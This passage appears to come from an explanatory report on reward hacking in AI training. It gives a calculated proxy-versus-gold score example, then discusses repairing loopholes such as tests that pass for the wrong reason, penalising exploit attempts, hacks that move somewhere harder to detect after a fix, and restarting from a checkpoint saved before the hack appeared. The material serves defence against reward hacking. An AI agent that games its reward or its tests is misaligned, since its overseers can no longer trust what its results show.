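β d log k

If α is 1, β is 0.5 and d is 4, a single round gives a gold score of 1.23 and two rounds give 2.61. These scores are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. The calculation must break down when the rounds become very short. Fresh feedback also doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random errors in the proxy.

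Repairing a loophole is often the easiest correction when the fault is specific, such as a test that passes for the wrong reason. OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning the training tasks, with AI agents and people checking them, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. But a repair can shift the problem to a place where it is harder to detect, as filtering did with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, so the team has to run the whole check again after each repair.

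The team also has to decide where to resume training. A new reward doesn't immediately undo what the agent learned from the old one, and *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that the agent may have learned more than the hack. If the team has saved a version from before the hack appeared, restarting from there takes some computing time but avoids the need to find and remove everything the agent learned along with the hack.
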